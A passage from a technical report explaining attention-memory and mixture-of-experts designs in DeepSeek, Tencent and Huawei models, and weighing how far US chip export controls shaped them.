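Here n is the length of the text, d is how many numbers represent a token, and b is how many texts the chip processes together. A larger b makes the second term small, but the first term, n/d, still grows with the text. In Shazeer's solution, multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share the same keys and values, but each head has its own queries. With h heads, this divides the n/d term by h.

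He tested the idea on a translation model with eight heads and 211 million parameters. The time to write one token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds on Google's own chips, while training time barely changed. Translation quality dropped slightly, from 26.7 to 26.5 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations. In a separate test on ordinary English text, perplexity rose from 29.9 to 30.2. A model with only one head, whose cache is just as small, had a perplexity of 31.2, so most of the benefit of several heads came from their separate queries.

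Multi-query attention cuts the cache drastically in large models, because they have more heads. It can also make training unstable. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), also at Google, trained several models with it from scratch. The loss spiked often, and all of these models failed when trained further on tasks with long texts. Their paper, *GQA*, proposed a compromise called grouped-query attention, which divides the heads into groups, and the heads in each group share one key and one value. The number of groups then replaces the number of heads in the formula for the cache.

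Ainslie and colleagues converted Google's T5-XXL model by averaging the tables that produce the keys and values within each group. They then trained the model for another 5 per cent of the original number of steps. The table shows the results on seven tests of summarising, translating and answering questions.

| Version of T5-XXL | Seconds per example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention | 1.51 | 47.2 |
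| Grouped-query attention, 8 groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.24 | 46.6 |

With eight groups, grouped-query attention nearly matched the speed of multi-query attention and the quality of multi-head attention. The team lacked the resources to train a grouped-query model of this size from scratch, so the scores apply only to converted models. Grouped-query attention nevertheless became common. Llama 3.1 405B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B both use it with eight groups.

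Zhao and colleagues mention that a model can also save cache memory by keeping only the most recent tokens, which makes it worse at reasoning over long texts, or by storing each number in fewer bits.

### How MLA works

DeepSeek introduced MLA in May 2024 with its model DeepSeek-V2. The company's founder has said the idea came from a young researcher. MLA uses the fact that the keys and values of all the heads are computed from the same list of numbers, which represents the token. In DeepSeek-V3 this list has 7,168 numbers. Ordinary multi-head attention would compute and store 16,384 numbers for the keys and another 16,384 for the values.

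MLA does this in two steps. A table called the down-projection first shortens the 7,168 numbers to 512, which form the latent vector. Two further tables, the up-projections, then expand the latent vector into keys and values for all 128 heads. With h for the token's numbers and c for the latent vector:

c = W_down · h

k = W_upK · c

v = W_upV · c

The model stores c and discards k and v. Training adjusts all three tables together, so the model learns which information to keep in the 512 numbers.

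Expanding the latent vector of every earlier token each time the model writes a new token would save memory but require an enormous amount of arithmetic. Rearranging the calculation avoids this. Suppose a latent vector is (2, 1), and the up-projection turns it into the key (2, 1, 3) by keeping both numbers and appending their sum. A head whose query is (1, 2, 1) compares it with the key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products: 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 7. The model can instead apply the up-projection to the query, in the other direction. The third entry of the key is the sum of both latent numbers, so the third entry of the query is added to each of the first two, giving (1 + 1, 2 + 1) = (2, 3). Comparing this with the latent vector gives the same result, 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7, without expanding the latent vector.

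The model therefore converts each head's query once and compares it directly with all the stored latent vectors, without computing the earlier keys. A similar shortcut works for the values, because mixing the latent vectors and then expanding the mixture gives the same result as expanding every vector and then mixing. *LIMINAL* (2025) describes how an operator can also merge the tables in advance, which engineers call absorption. The operator merges the key up-projection with the table that produces the queries, and the value up-projection with the table that produces the layer's output.

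Absorption conflicts with rotary position embedding, the usual way of telling a model where each token stands in the text. This method groups the numbers in a query or key into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. The comparison between a query and a key then depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, explain that the rotation falls between the two tables that absorption would merge. The rotation differs for every distance, so no single merged table can contain it.

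DeepSeek solved this by handling position separately. Each token gets an additional key of 64 numbers, which carries the rotation and which all heads share, and each head gets an additional query of the same length. The score for a pair of tokens adds the two comparisons:

score = (content query · content key + position query · position key) / √(128 + 64)

The model stores the 64-number position key alongside the 512-number latent vector. When DeepSeek extended V3's context length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, it adjusted the rotation only in the position key.

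MLA can run in either an expanded or an absorbed form. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek, 2025), V3.1 used the expanded form, which computes the full keys and values, during training and prompt processing, and the absorbed form when generating text. This is probably because the expanded form needs less arithmetic. For one head and one earlier token, it takes 320 multiplications, while the absorbed form takes 1,088. During generation, the extra arithmetic adds little time because the processor would otherwise be waiting for data.

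The absorbed form is a kind of multi-query attention, since all 128 heads read the same stored vector. The chip therefore uses each number it reads for 128 heads, which raises the work per byte from one operation to about 242. This is close to the 295 operations that an H100 or H800 can perform in the time it takes to read a byte. An H20 can perform only about 37, so on that chip MLA would shift the bottleneck from memory to arithmetic.

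### The saving in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. At two bytes per number, that is 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token. The table compares this with the two grouped-query models for which Zhao and colleagues give figures, and with a hypothetical DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary multi-head attention.

| Model | Attention | Numbers per token and layer | Layers | Bytes per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
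|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, hypothetical | Multi-head | 32,768 | 61 | 3,997,696 | 400 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query | 2,048 | 126 | 516,096 | 52 GB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Grouped-query | 2,048 | 80 | 327,680 | 33 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MLA | 576 | 61 | 70,272 | 7 GB |

An H100 takes about 15 milliseconds to read 52 GB and about 2 milliseconds to read 7 GB, so the difference affects speed as well as capacity.

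The comparison with Llama overstates what MLA contributes. Llama's cache is 7.3 times as large, but only 3.6 times as large per layer, because Llama has about twice as many layers. MLA uses as much memory as grouped-query attention would with 2.25 groups. It saves much more, a factor of 57, compared with multi-head attention, which many developers of large models had already given up by 2024.

### Does the compression cost quality?

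The main argument for MLA over grouped-query attention is that it saves memory without making the model worse. In DeepSeek's own experiments for V2, MLA performed better than multi-head attention, while multi-query and grouped-query attention performed worse. Wang and Kantarcioglu call MLA's result surprising, because a compressed vector can't hold more information than the full keys and values. They suspect that the separate position key accounts for the improvement, but DeepSeek published no experiment that isolates its effect. In its V3 report, DeepSeek claimed only that MLA performs comparably to multi-head attention.

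These experiments didn't compare MLA directly with grouped-query attention, its main competitor. *TransMLA* (2025) compared them theoretically, proving that any grouped-query model can be rewritten as an MLA model. Grouped-query attention copies each stored key to all the heads in its group, and MLA's up-projection can do the same. It can also combine the stored numbers differently for each head, so MLA can express more. The proof doesn't show how well a model with MLA will learn.

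MLA did less well in *Multi-matrix Factorization Attention* (2024), which proposed a rival design and compared several types of attention in models with about 1 billion parameters. The rival had both lower perplexity and a smaller cache than MLA. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because MLA's settings came from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a different model.

The best-known figures for MLA's efficiency compare DeepSeek-V2 with the company's earlier model, DeepSeek 67B. *DeepSeek V2 MLA technical review* (2026) reports that V2 had a 93.3 per cent smaller KV cache and could generate up to 5.76 times as many tokens in the same time. Both figures compare whole models, not MLA alone. DeepSeek 67B is dense, while V2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters per token, which accounts for part of the higher throughput.

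Measurements of MLA alone vary widely with the baseline. Red Hat's *A Compressed Summary* reports on adding MLA to vLLM, a popular program for running language models. On a server with eight H200s, MLA let the cache hold 512,000 tokens instead of 54,560 and let the server process 128 requests at a time instead of 13. With few users, however, multi-head attention produced the first token of an answer faster.

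The gain over grouped-query attention is much smaller. *MLAfication* (2026) converted Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, from grouped-query attention to MLA and measured 1.03 to 1.55 times the original throughput. Keeping grouped-query attention but switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gave 1.09 to 1.50 times. For a model of this size, a developer could get about the same speed by switching to 8-bit numbers, which is a simpler change.

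### Reading only part of the text

MLA makes each entry in the cache smaller, but the model still reads an entry for every earlier token. Attention work therefore grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long takes a hundred times as much. Sparse attention limits this growth by having the model read only some of the earlier entries for each token.

Many earlier methods added this selection to a finished model. Yuan and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, gave two reasons why this often works less well than hoped. A model trained with full attention spreads its attention widely, and in one earlier study the top 20 per cent of tokens received only 70 per cent of it. Selection also saves less time than expected, because chips read continuous blocks of memory much faster than scattered entries. If heads that share a cache choose different tokens, the chip must read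 all the tokens that any of them chose.

Native Sparse Attention is part of the model from the start of training. It combines a coarse summary of each block of text, full detail for the blocks whose summaries best match the query, and full detail for the most recent tokens. The model learns how much weight to give each. In a test with a 27-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, the method matched or beat full attention on average and ran considerably faster on texts of 64,000 tokens.

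DeepSeek used a different version in V3.2, which it released in 2025. This model keeps MLA and adds a small component called the lightning indexer, which gives every earlier token a score:

score = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ · k)

The sum runs over a small number of indexer heads. Each has a query qⱼ and a weight wⱼ that depend on the current token, and k is a key that the indexer computes for the earlier token. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, or about one in 64 in a text of 128,000 tokens. The selection works well with MLA because all 128 main attention heads share the same latent vectors, so the chip reads each selected vector once for all of them.

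DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus. For the first 1,000 training steps, it froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer to predict where the full attention went. It then turned on the selection and trained the indexer and the rest of the model together on another 944 billion tokens. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality on short or long texts. An experimental release with the same architecture scored four points higher than V3.1-Terminus on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents. Users of the comparison site Chatbot Arena rated the two models about equally.

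Sparse attention reduces reading and arithmetic, but it doesn't shrink the cache, because the model has to keep the vectors of all earlier tokens in case a later token selects them. The indexer also has to score every earlier token, so its work still grows with the square of the text's length, although each comparison takes little compute. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that every layer runs its own indexer, and that together the indexers take up a significant share of the attention work on long texts. It proposes reusing one layer's selection in other layers.

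### Merging tokens in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026, shortens the cache by letting one entry represent many tokens. Liu and Li (2026), in *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference*, contrast this with methods such as MLA, which shrink each entry but keep roughly one per token.

The model mostly alternates between two kinds of layer. Layers with compressed sparse attention merge every four tokens into one entry. Each entry is a weighted average of the numbers from those four tokens and the four before them, with weights that the model computes from the tokens. An indexer like the one in V3.2 then selects which entries to read, up to 1,024 in V4-Pro and 512 in V4-Flash. Layers with heavily compressed attention merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the entries. For a text of one million tokens, a layer of the first kind in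 V4-Pro holds 250,000 entries and reads 1,024 of them, while a layer of the second kind holds and reads about 7,800.

A token can read only the merged entries of completed blocks, which would leave out the text immediately before it, so both kinds of layer also keep separate entries for the latest 128 tokens. Each merged entry has 512 numbers, which all heads share and use directly as both key and value. V4 has dropped MLA's up-projections and returned to a form of Shazeer's multi-query attention. It also stores most of these numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which nearly halves the cache.

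DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* that, with one million tokens of earlier text, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much arithmetic per new token as V3.2 and 10 per cent as much cache. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10 per cent and 7 per cent. One million tokens is well beyond the 128,000-token length at which DeepSeek trained V3.2. The arithmetic figures cover the whole model, so they already account for V4-Pro having more active parameters than V3.2.

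DeepSeek also says V4's cache is about 2 per cent of the size of the cache in a typical model that uses grouped-query attention with eight groups. With 61 layers, such a model would need 250 GB for a million tokens, so V4-Pro needs about 5 GB, which is less than DeepSeek-V3 uses for 100,000 tokens.

Merging makes the model harder to run. Many operators speed up text generation by having a small component guess several tokens ahead, then having the main model check them together. Liu and Li, at Baidu and Fudan University, wanted to check several alternative sequences of guesses at once. Because V4's entries combine several tokens, a wrong guess can end up in the same entry as correct text and affect everything that follows. They had to store the merged entries for each alternative temporarily until the model had accepted one. Checking several alternatives raised throughput by up to 18.5 per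 cent over checking a single sequence.

DeepSeek's engineers attribute V4's design to the demand for longer texts. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they tend to do better when they write more, but attention needs more computing resources as the text grows, which limits how long they can continue. The engineers also mention analysing large collections of documents and running software agents that work through many steps. Zhao and colleagues gave a similarly general reason for saving memory in V3. They wrote that the memory demands of language models grow by more than 1,000 per cent a year, while the capacity of high-speed memory typically grows by less than 50 per cent.

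## Which design choices trace to a particular restricted chip?

Growing memory demand affects every developer, whatever chips it owns, so tracing a design choice to a restricted chip takes more specific evidence, ideally a statement from the developer that the chip's limits led to the choice. DeepSeek has made such statements about the H800, and Huawei has described how it fitted models to its Ascend chips. There is much less evidence for the H20.

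Some of these choices, such as the rule for selecting experts, are part of the model itself, so everyone who downloads it gets them. Others affect only how the developer divides the work among its chips and are not part of the finished model.

### How DeepSeek trained on chips with slow links

Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it is inefficient when NVLink bandwidth is limited. Tensor parallelism is one way to split a model over many chips. It cuts each table of parameters into pieces and gives each chip one piece. The chips all work on the same token, but each computes only part of the result, so they must add up their partial results before they can continue. They do this after the attention part and again after the feed-forward part of every layer, usually over NVLink.

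A rough calculation with theoretical speeds and 16-bit numbers supports them. If eight chips split DeepSeek-V3 this way, each needs about 0.15 microseconds per token and layer to do the arithmetic for a prediction. Each must also send about 50 kilobytes to the others, which takes 0.11 microseconds over an H100's NVLink and 0.25 over an H800's. Communication therefore takes less time than the arithmetic on an H100 but more on an H800. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, communication would take a little longer than the arithmetic even on an H100, and three times as long on an H800.

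This is the most direct link between the 2022 rule and a decision by DeepSeek's engineers. Nvidia cut NVLink's bandwidth to satisfy the rule, and the engineers gave up tensor parallelism, which depends on NVLink. The decision concerned only the training process. Zhao and colleagues add that DeepSeek still uses tensor parallelism selectively in inference, where it can shorten the wait for each token.

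For training, DeepSeek combined two other methods. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the next chip. This needs much less communication, but some chips sit idle at the start and end of each batch. Expert parallelism places a layer's experts on different chips, which creates heavy traffic between them. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 says that this traffic took roughly as long as the calculation, so a chip that alternated between the two would calculate only about half the time.

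DeepSeek responded with a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds batches of text into the pipeline from both ends. It pairs a batch at the prediction stage with one at the correction stage, so that a chip calculates for one while exchanging data for the other. According to Zhao and colleagues, DualPipe also shortens the idle periods and evens out memory use between chips.

Hiding the traffic still takes up some arithmetic capacity. The H800 has 132 small processors, called streaming multiprocessors. During training, DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of them (15 per cent) to communication, which made them unavailable for the model's own calculations. These processors prepared network messages, forwarded data between InfiniBand and NVLink, added up the experts' results and converted number formats. During inference, DeepSeek uses the network cards to move the data directly, which leaves all the processors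 free.

The engineers also shrank the data by sending each token's numbers to the experts in 8 bits instead of 16, which halved that part of the traffic. They then invented a logarithmic 8-bit format that was more accurate than the standard ones in tests on models with about 7 billion parameters. They left it out of the system because converting numbers to and from this format during communication could add 50 to 100 per cent to the overhead.

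### Node-limited routing

Node-limited routing is an adaptation to the H800 that became part of DeepSeek-V3. It restricts each token to experts on at most four servers (nodes).

Zhao and colleagues explain the rule with an example of 8 servers that hold 8 chips each. The 256 ordinary experts of a layer are spread evenly, with 32 on each server and 4 on each chip, and a token uses eight of them. Sending one token's numbers to another server over InfiniBand takes time t, so if the eight experts are on eight different servers, the transfer takes 8t. If several of them share a server, the token needs to cross InfiniBand only once to reach that server, and the chips there can pass copies to one another over NVLink. Sending a token to experts on M servers therefore takes Mt, and the rule keeps M at four or less, which reduces the maximum from 8t to 4t.

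To apply the limit, the router first adds up the two highest expert scores on each server and keeps the four servers with the highest totals. It then picks the eight highest-scoring experts on those servers. A token can miss one of its best experts if that expert is on a server with otherwise low scores. DeepSeek checked the effect on accuracy with small models before using the rule in V3.

Limiting each token to four servers halves traffic only in the worst case, when its eight experts would otherwise be on eight different servers. If the router picked eight experts at random, they would occupy 5.3 of the eight servers on average, so most tokens would stay well below 8t even without the limit. Compared with that average, the limit reduces traffic by about a quarter.

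Node-limited routing suits the H800, but it is less clear that the export rule caused this design. Zhao and colleagues justify it by the H800's two unequal networks, in which NVLink is four times as fast as a chip's InfiniBand connection. But the export rule led Nvidia to slow only NVLink, so it did not create the InfiniBand bottleneck that this routing relieves. An H100 has 450 GB per second of NVLink in one direction, and Nvidia's own H100 servers have the same 400-gigabit InfiniBand cards, so NVLink is nine times as fast there. InfiniBand would be just as much of a bottleneck on H100s, and the chips would have even more NVLink capacity for passing on copies.

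The restriction may have mattered more by limiting the number of chips, since regulatory constraints also kept DeepSeek's cluster small. But Zhao and colleagues don't connect that shortage to node-limited routing or any other particular design choice.

### Why DeepSeek-V4 could drop the limit

DeepSeek removed the limit less than a year and a half after V3's release. The company writes in *DeepSeek-V4* that it redesigned the division of work among chips to keep training efficient without it. The same report gives a condition for hiding all expert traffic behind calculation:

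C / B ≤ calculation per token and expert / data per token and expert

C is the chip's arithmetic speed and B is its interconnect bandwidth. Each token is represented by h numbers, and each expert has an internal width of d. An expert consists of three tables with h × d entries each. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per entry, or 6hd operations in total. Sending the token to the expert takes one byte per number and sending the result back takes two, for a total of 3h bytes. Dividing 6hd by 3h gives 2d. V4-Pro's experts have a width of 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 FLOP per byte.

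The size of the token's list cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the expert's width. V3's experts were 2,048 wide, which gives 4,096 FLOP per byte. DeepSeek then made the experts 50% wider, so it had 50% more computation with which to hide the transfer of each byte.

The table applies V4-Pro's condition to the Nvidia chips. It uses theoretical 8-bit arithmetic speeds, because V4's experts calculate at that speed, and assumes all traffic uses one kind of connection.

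| Chip and connection | Arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | One-way bandwidth (GB/s) | FLOP per byte | Below 6,144? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, NVLink | 1,979 | 450 | 4,398 | Yes |
| H800, NVLink | 1,979 | 200 | 9,895 | No |
| H20, NVLink | 296 | 450 | 658 | Yes |
| H100 or H800, InfiniBand | 1,979 | 50 | 39,580 | No |
| H20, InfiniBand | 296 | 50 | 5,920 | Yes |

The H100 meets the condition over NVLink and the H800 does not, so the export limit makes a difference there. Both chips fail it by a wide margin over InfiniBand. Real calculations run below the theoretical maximum, which makes the condition easier to meet, but is unlikely to do so by a factor of six.

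DeepSeek nevertheless found that communication took less time than calculation in V4's MoE layers. The system divides each layer's experts into small groups called waves. While the chips calculate for one wave, they fetch the tokens for the next and send back the results of the previous one. This overlap makes ordinary inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as in a system without it, and tasks that need very quick answers up to 1.96 times as fast. DeepSeek advises chipmakers to aim for the balance point in the formula, because bandwidth beyond it brings little benefit.

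Software alone probably doesn't explain the change, since H800s connected by InfiniBand fall far short of the condition. An unnamed senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips despite the controls, but the basis for the claim is unclear. If the claim is true, DeepSeek no longer had to work around the H800 when it dropped the rule.

### FP8 training

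DeepSeek-V3 was also the first large open-weight model whose developer publicly reported training with FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits. Nothing specific to the H800 called for FP8, although commentators often list it among the responses to the controls. The H800 and H100 both support the format, and Zhao and colleagues note that Nvidia's own training software had offered it for some time.

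The chip processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers and needs half the memory to store them. But 8 bits can represent only a few distinct values, so developers multiply the numbers by a scaling factor that makes the largest one just fit the format. If thousands of numbers share one factor, a single extreme value makes most of the others so small that they lose detail.

DeepSeek limited this damage by giving a separate scaling factor to each group of 128 numbers passing through the model and to each block of 128 × 128 parameters. In DeepSeek's tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, accuracy was less than 0.25 per cent worse than with 16-bit training.

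The FP8 training method had to work around weaknesses shared by Nvidia's entire Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. When these chips add up products of 8-bit numbers, they keep only 13 binary digits of the fraction, which can make training large models unstable. They also have to move partial results to slower processors to apply the scaling factors. An American company training in FP8 on H100s would face the same problems. FP8 halves the data sent to the experts, which is especially useful with slow links, but any developer that wants to save computing power has a reason to use it.

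### The H20 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

Nvidia's second chip for China, the H20, has almost the opposite weakness. It calculates so slowly that its links easily keep up, even over InfiniBand. A developer using H20s therefore has little reason to limit each token's experts to four servers, but strong reason to reduce computation.

Mixture-of-experts models suit the H20 because they need less compute per token than dense models of similar size. At full 16-bit speed, a single H20 would need about 53 years to train DeepSeek-V3 on a trillion tokens, compared with more than 520 years for the dense Llama 3.1 405B. The H20's ample memory also helps with inference. A server with eight H20s has 768 GB, enough for all of DeepSeek-V3's experts and 97 GB of KV caches, while the model doesn't fit on a server with eight H800s.

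The H20 gives developers less reason to use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which reads less memory but needs more arithmetic. DeepSeek also published its fine-grained MoE in January 2024 and MLA in May, before it could have had much experience with the H20, which went into mass production only in the second quarter of that year.

The best-documented case of training on H20s is Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight MoE model from the Chinese internet company Tencent. Tencent states in the documentation that it trained the model on H20s. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined the model's code in *Whack-a-Chip*, soon after Tencent released it in November 2024. The code is consistent with Tencent's statement. It uses Nvidia's library for communication between chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia's older chips don't support, and direct transfers between chips that Nvidia allows only on data-centre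 products. Several other Nvidia chips also support these features, so only Tencent's statement identifies the H20.

Tencent trained with DeepSpeed, a Microsoft software library, in a mode where each chip stores only a share of the parameters, the corrections to them and the running statistics that determine the size of the next correction. Each chip fetches the rest from other chips when it needs them. This saves memory but adds traffic between chips, which the H20's links can easily carry.

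Gupta and colleagues argue that this kind of software, together with MoE and 16-bit numbers, allowed Tencent to get around the limits of the hardware. All three were standard methods, and Gupta and colleagues point out that American university laboratories use similar ones when they can't get good chips. Tencent's documentation names the chip but doesn't give it as the reason for any part of the design. The clearest sign of the H20's influence is that Tencent didn't process large batches of text in small portions and combine the corrections afterwards, as developers short of memory often do. Gupta and colleagues attribute this choice to the H20's 96 GB of memory.

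Hunyuan-Large is good evidence that a developer could train a large model on a chip the rules allowed at the time, but weak evidence that the chip changed the model's design. Tencent also reported experiments on restricted A100s for an image model released in May 2024, so it did not depend on permitted chips for all its work.

### How Huawei fitted its models to Ascend

The controls affect Huawei's Ascend chips differently, by limiting the supply of manufacturing tools and high-bandwidth memory. Chinese developers have turned to Ascend partly because they cannot buy enough Nvidia chips. Huawei also develops the Pangu language models and has published unusually detailed accounts of how it chose their dimensions.

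The clearest change to a model's structure appears in *Pangu Pro MoE* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) and is meant to even out the load between chips. The paper gives the example of 24 experts on four chips, where a token that uses eight experts might need four on one chip and none on another. A simulation with 64 experts on eight chips, a batch of 16 tokens and randomly chosen experts almost always produced some imbalance.

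The team therefore divided the experts into groups, one group per chip, and made the router pick the same number from each. Pangu Pro MoE has 64 ordinary experts in eight groups and uses the highest-scoring expert in each group, along with four shared experts. This rule guarantees that every group has the same amount of work for each token, whereas DeepSeek's bias method only encourages an even load over time.

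Picking one expert from each of eight groups limits a token to 8⁸, or 16,777,216, combinations. A free choice of 8 from 64 would allow about 264 times as many. If a token's two best experts are in the same group, the token can use only one of them. Huawei still needs a penalty during training to keep the load even within each group.

In training, the grouping cut the differences in running time between chips by more than half. Uneven load slows down any set of chips, so the grouping would also work on Nvidia hardware. The model's dimensions are more closely tied to Ascend. The team considered models with 60 to 80 billion parameters and used a simulator to predict how fast each would run on two Ascend inference systems, based on arithmetic speed, memory and the links between chips. It chose a model with 72 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active. In inference, this model writes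 1,148 tokens per second per card on the faster system. Huawei used about 4,000 Ascend chips and 13 trillion tokens for pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), the same team looked for the best dimensions for a much larger model. It simulated about 10,000 configurations and chose one that closely resembles DeepSeek-V3.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Pangu Ultra MoE |
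|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 718 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Numbers that represent a token | 7,168 | 7,680 |
| Ordinary experts per layer | 256, of which a token uses 8 | 256, of which a token uses 8 |
| Shared experts per layer | 1 | 1 |
| Attention | MLA with 128 heads | MLA with 128 heads |
| Chips in training | 2,048 H800s | About 6,000 Ascends |
| Tensor parallelism in training | Avoided | Across 8 chips |

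One of the other seven finalists had exactly DeepSeek-V3's dimensions as listed here. The team says the token lists are longer because Ascend is fast at arithmetic compared with its memory and links. A longer list adds more arithmetic than communication, so it makes better use of the chip. In the simulations, shorter lists lowered speed by about 4 to 25 per cent. The team also found that MLA suits Ascend better than grouped-query attention, because MLA does more arithmetic per byte it reads. The number of experts is 256, a power of two, because that divides evenly among the chips.

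The resemblance is partly a result of how Huawei searched for a design. The team started from existing MoE models, including DeepSeek's, and varied their dimensions, so it was unlikely to find a completely different design. Within that range, however, changing the chip altered the best design only slightly.

The Ascend hardware had a larger effect on training. The chips within an Ascend server have fast connections, so Huawei split tables across eight of them, a method DeepSeek had avoided on the H800. Expert traffic between servers was still a bottleneck, so Huawei first exchanged tokens between servers and then distributed them to the right experts inside each server, much as DeepSeek had sent each token across InfiniBand once and copied it over NVLink. Memory was also short, so the chips temporarily moved some intermediate results to the server's main memory and recalculated others when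 needed. These and other improvements raised the share of the system's theoretical arithmetic speed used in training from 18.9 to 30.0 per cent.

Memory is still a problem for a more recent model trained on Ascend. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model for understanding and generating images that its developers trained, tested and deployed entirely on Ascend. They say each chip's memory was the tightest limit on training. Most of their adaptations are in software. One component redirects instructions written for Nvidia chips to Ascend, so they didn't have to rewrite them in the model's code. They also replaced the program that runs the 256 experts in each layer with one built from Ascend's own functions.

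### Zhipu and DeepSeek on Ascend

Outside Huawei, it is often hard to tell whether a company trains models on Ascend or only runs finished ones on it. Zhipu (now Z.ai) announced that it had trained its image model GLM-Image entirely on Ascend. The evidence is weaker for GLM-5, its much larger language model, which has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion per token. The company's model card, *GLM-5*, gives instructions for running the model on Ascend, which is separate from training it there. An overview of the model, also titled *GLM-5*, cites Reuters for the claim that Zhipu trained it entirely on Ascend, but notes that the company has not confirmed this. Even if the claim is true, GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, so that part of the design did not originate with Zhipu's use of Ascend.

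DeepSeek first used Huawei's Ascend chips for inference. Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), a news report, dates the first large deployment to around the Chinese New Year of 2025, after Huawei's leadership decided on 28 January that its cloud service should quickly support DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek had released V3, which it designed around the H800, only weeks earlier, so the model evidently didn't need a new architecture to run on a different chip.

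DeepSeek took Huawei's Ascend chips into account while developing V4. *DeepSeek-V4* confirms that the company tested its method of overlapping communication and calculation on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The reported speedups are for inference, and DeepSeek at first released only the Nvidia version of the program. Huawei said its chips were used for some of V4's training, according to The Jakarta Post's *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* (2026). That statement doesn't specify which stage of training.

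Post-training, which teaches a finished base model to follow instructions and reason, usually needs far less computing power than pre-training. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported in June the Shenzhen government's statement that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had post-trained V4-Pro and adjusted all its parameters. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical paper released in July, covers the same kind of post-training for the V4 family. Both concern models that DeepSeek had already pre-trained. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but were struggling with the far more complex process of training.

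The evidence for inference has become much stronger since then. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that on 30 September DeepSeek added Ascend support to several of its public code libraries, including those for MLA and for communication between experts. In December, DeepSeek released the complete program it uses to serve a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on the Ascend 950. Over two hours of normal operation, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the typical wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens a second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Most of the input was already in a cache from earlier requests, which shortened the wait. The program also runs on Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to Hopper, so DeepSeek has not tied the model to Huawei's hardware.

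Reports of DeepSeek's plans to train on Huawei's Ascend chips rely on unnamed sources. Liu and Osawa, in *DeepSeek Opts for Huawei Chips to Train Some Models*, cited three people who said the company would train smaller models on Huawei chips and keep using Nvidia's for its largest. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cited two people who said DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had described training on Chinese chips as a major priority. He reportedly expected the first deliveries of Huawei's training chips as early as the fourth quarter of the year. Minutes of an investor meeting, covered in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, also mention that DeepSeek is working closely with Huawei to optimise models for Ascend. According to the minutes, DeepSeek's computing power is equivalent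 to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, roughly ten times the number used for V3.

The most ambitious reported plan is to train DeepSeek's next major model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily attributed the plan to industry sources in November 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Eastmoney's version specifies pre-training, and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the Ascend 950 as the main training chip. All three articles appeared on 3 and 4 November and may rely on the same sources.

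If the plan goes ahead, DeepSeek will have to fit its largest training run to Ascend's limits for the first time. Those limits vary even among chips with the same name. Shan and Patel found versions of the Ascend 950 with different numbers of processor cores and amounts of memory, although some may exist only for testing. They explain that many of Huawei's processors and memory stacks fall short of specification, so the company pairs weaker processors with weaker memory and sells them as separate versions.

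## Would these designs have appeared without the controls?

People who credit the export controls with making Chinese models efficient make three different claims, often without separating them. The strongest is that without the controls, nobody would have developed these designs for many years, if ever. A weaker claim is that the controls sped up designs that were already coming. The weakest is that the controls shaped only details, such as how many servers one token's experts can be spread across, in models that would otherwise have looked much the same.

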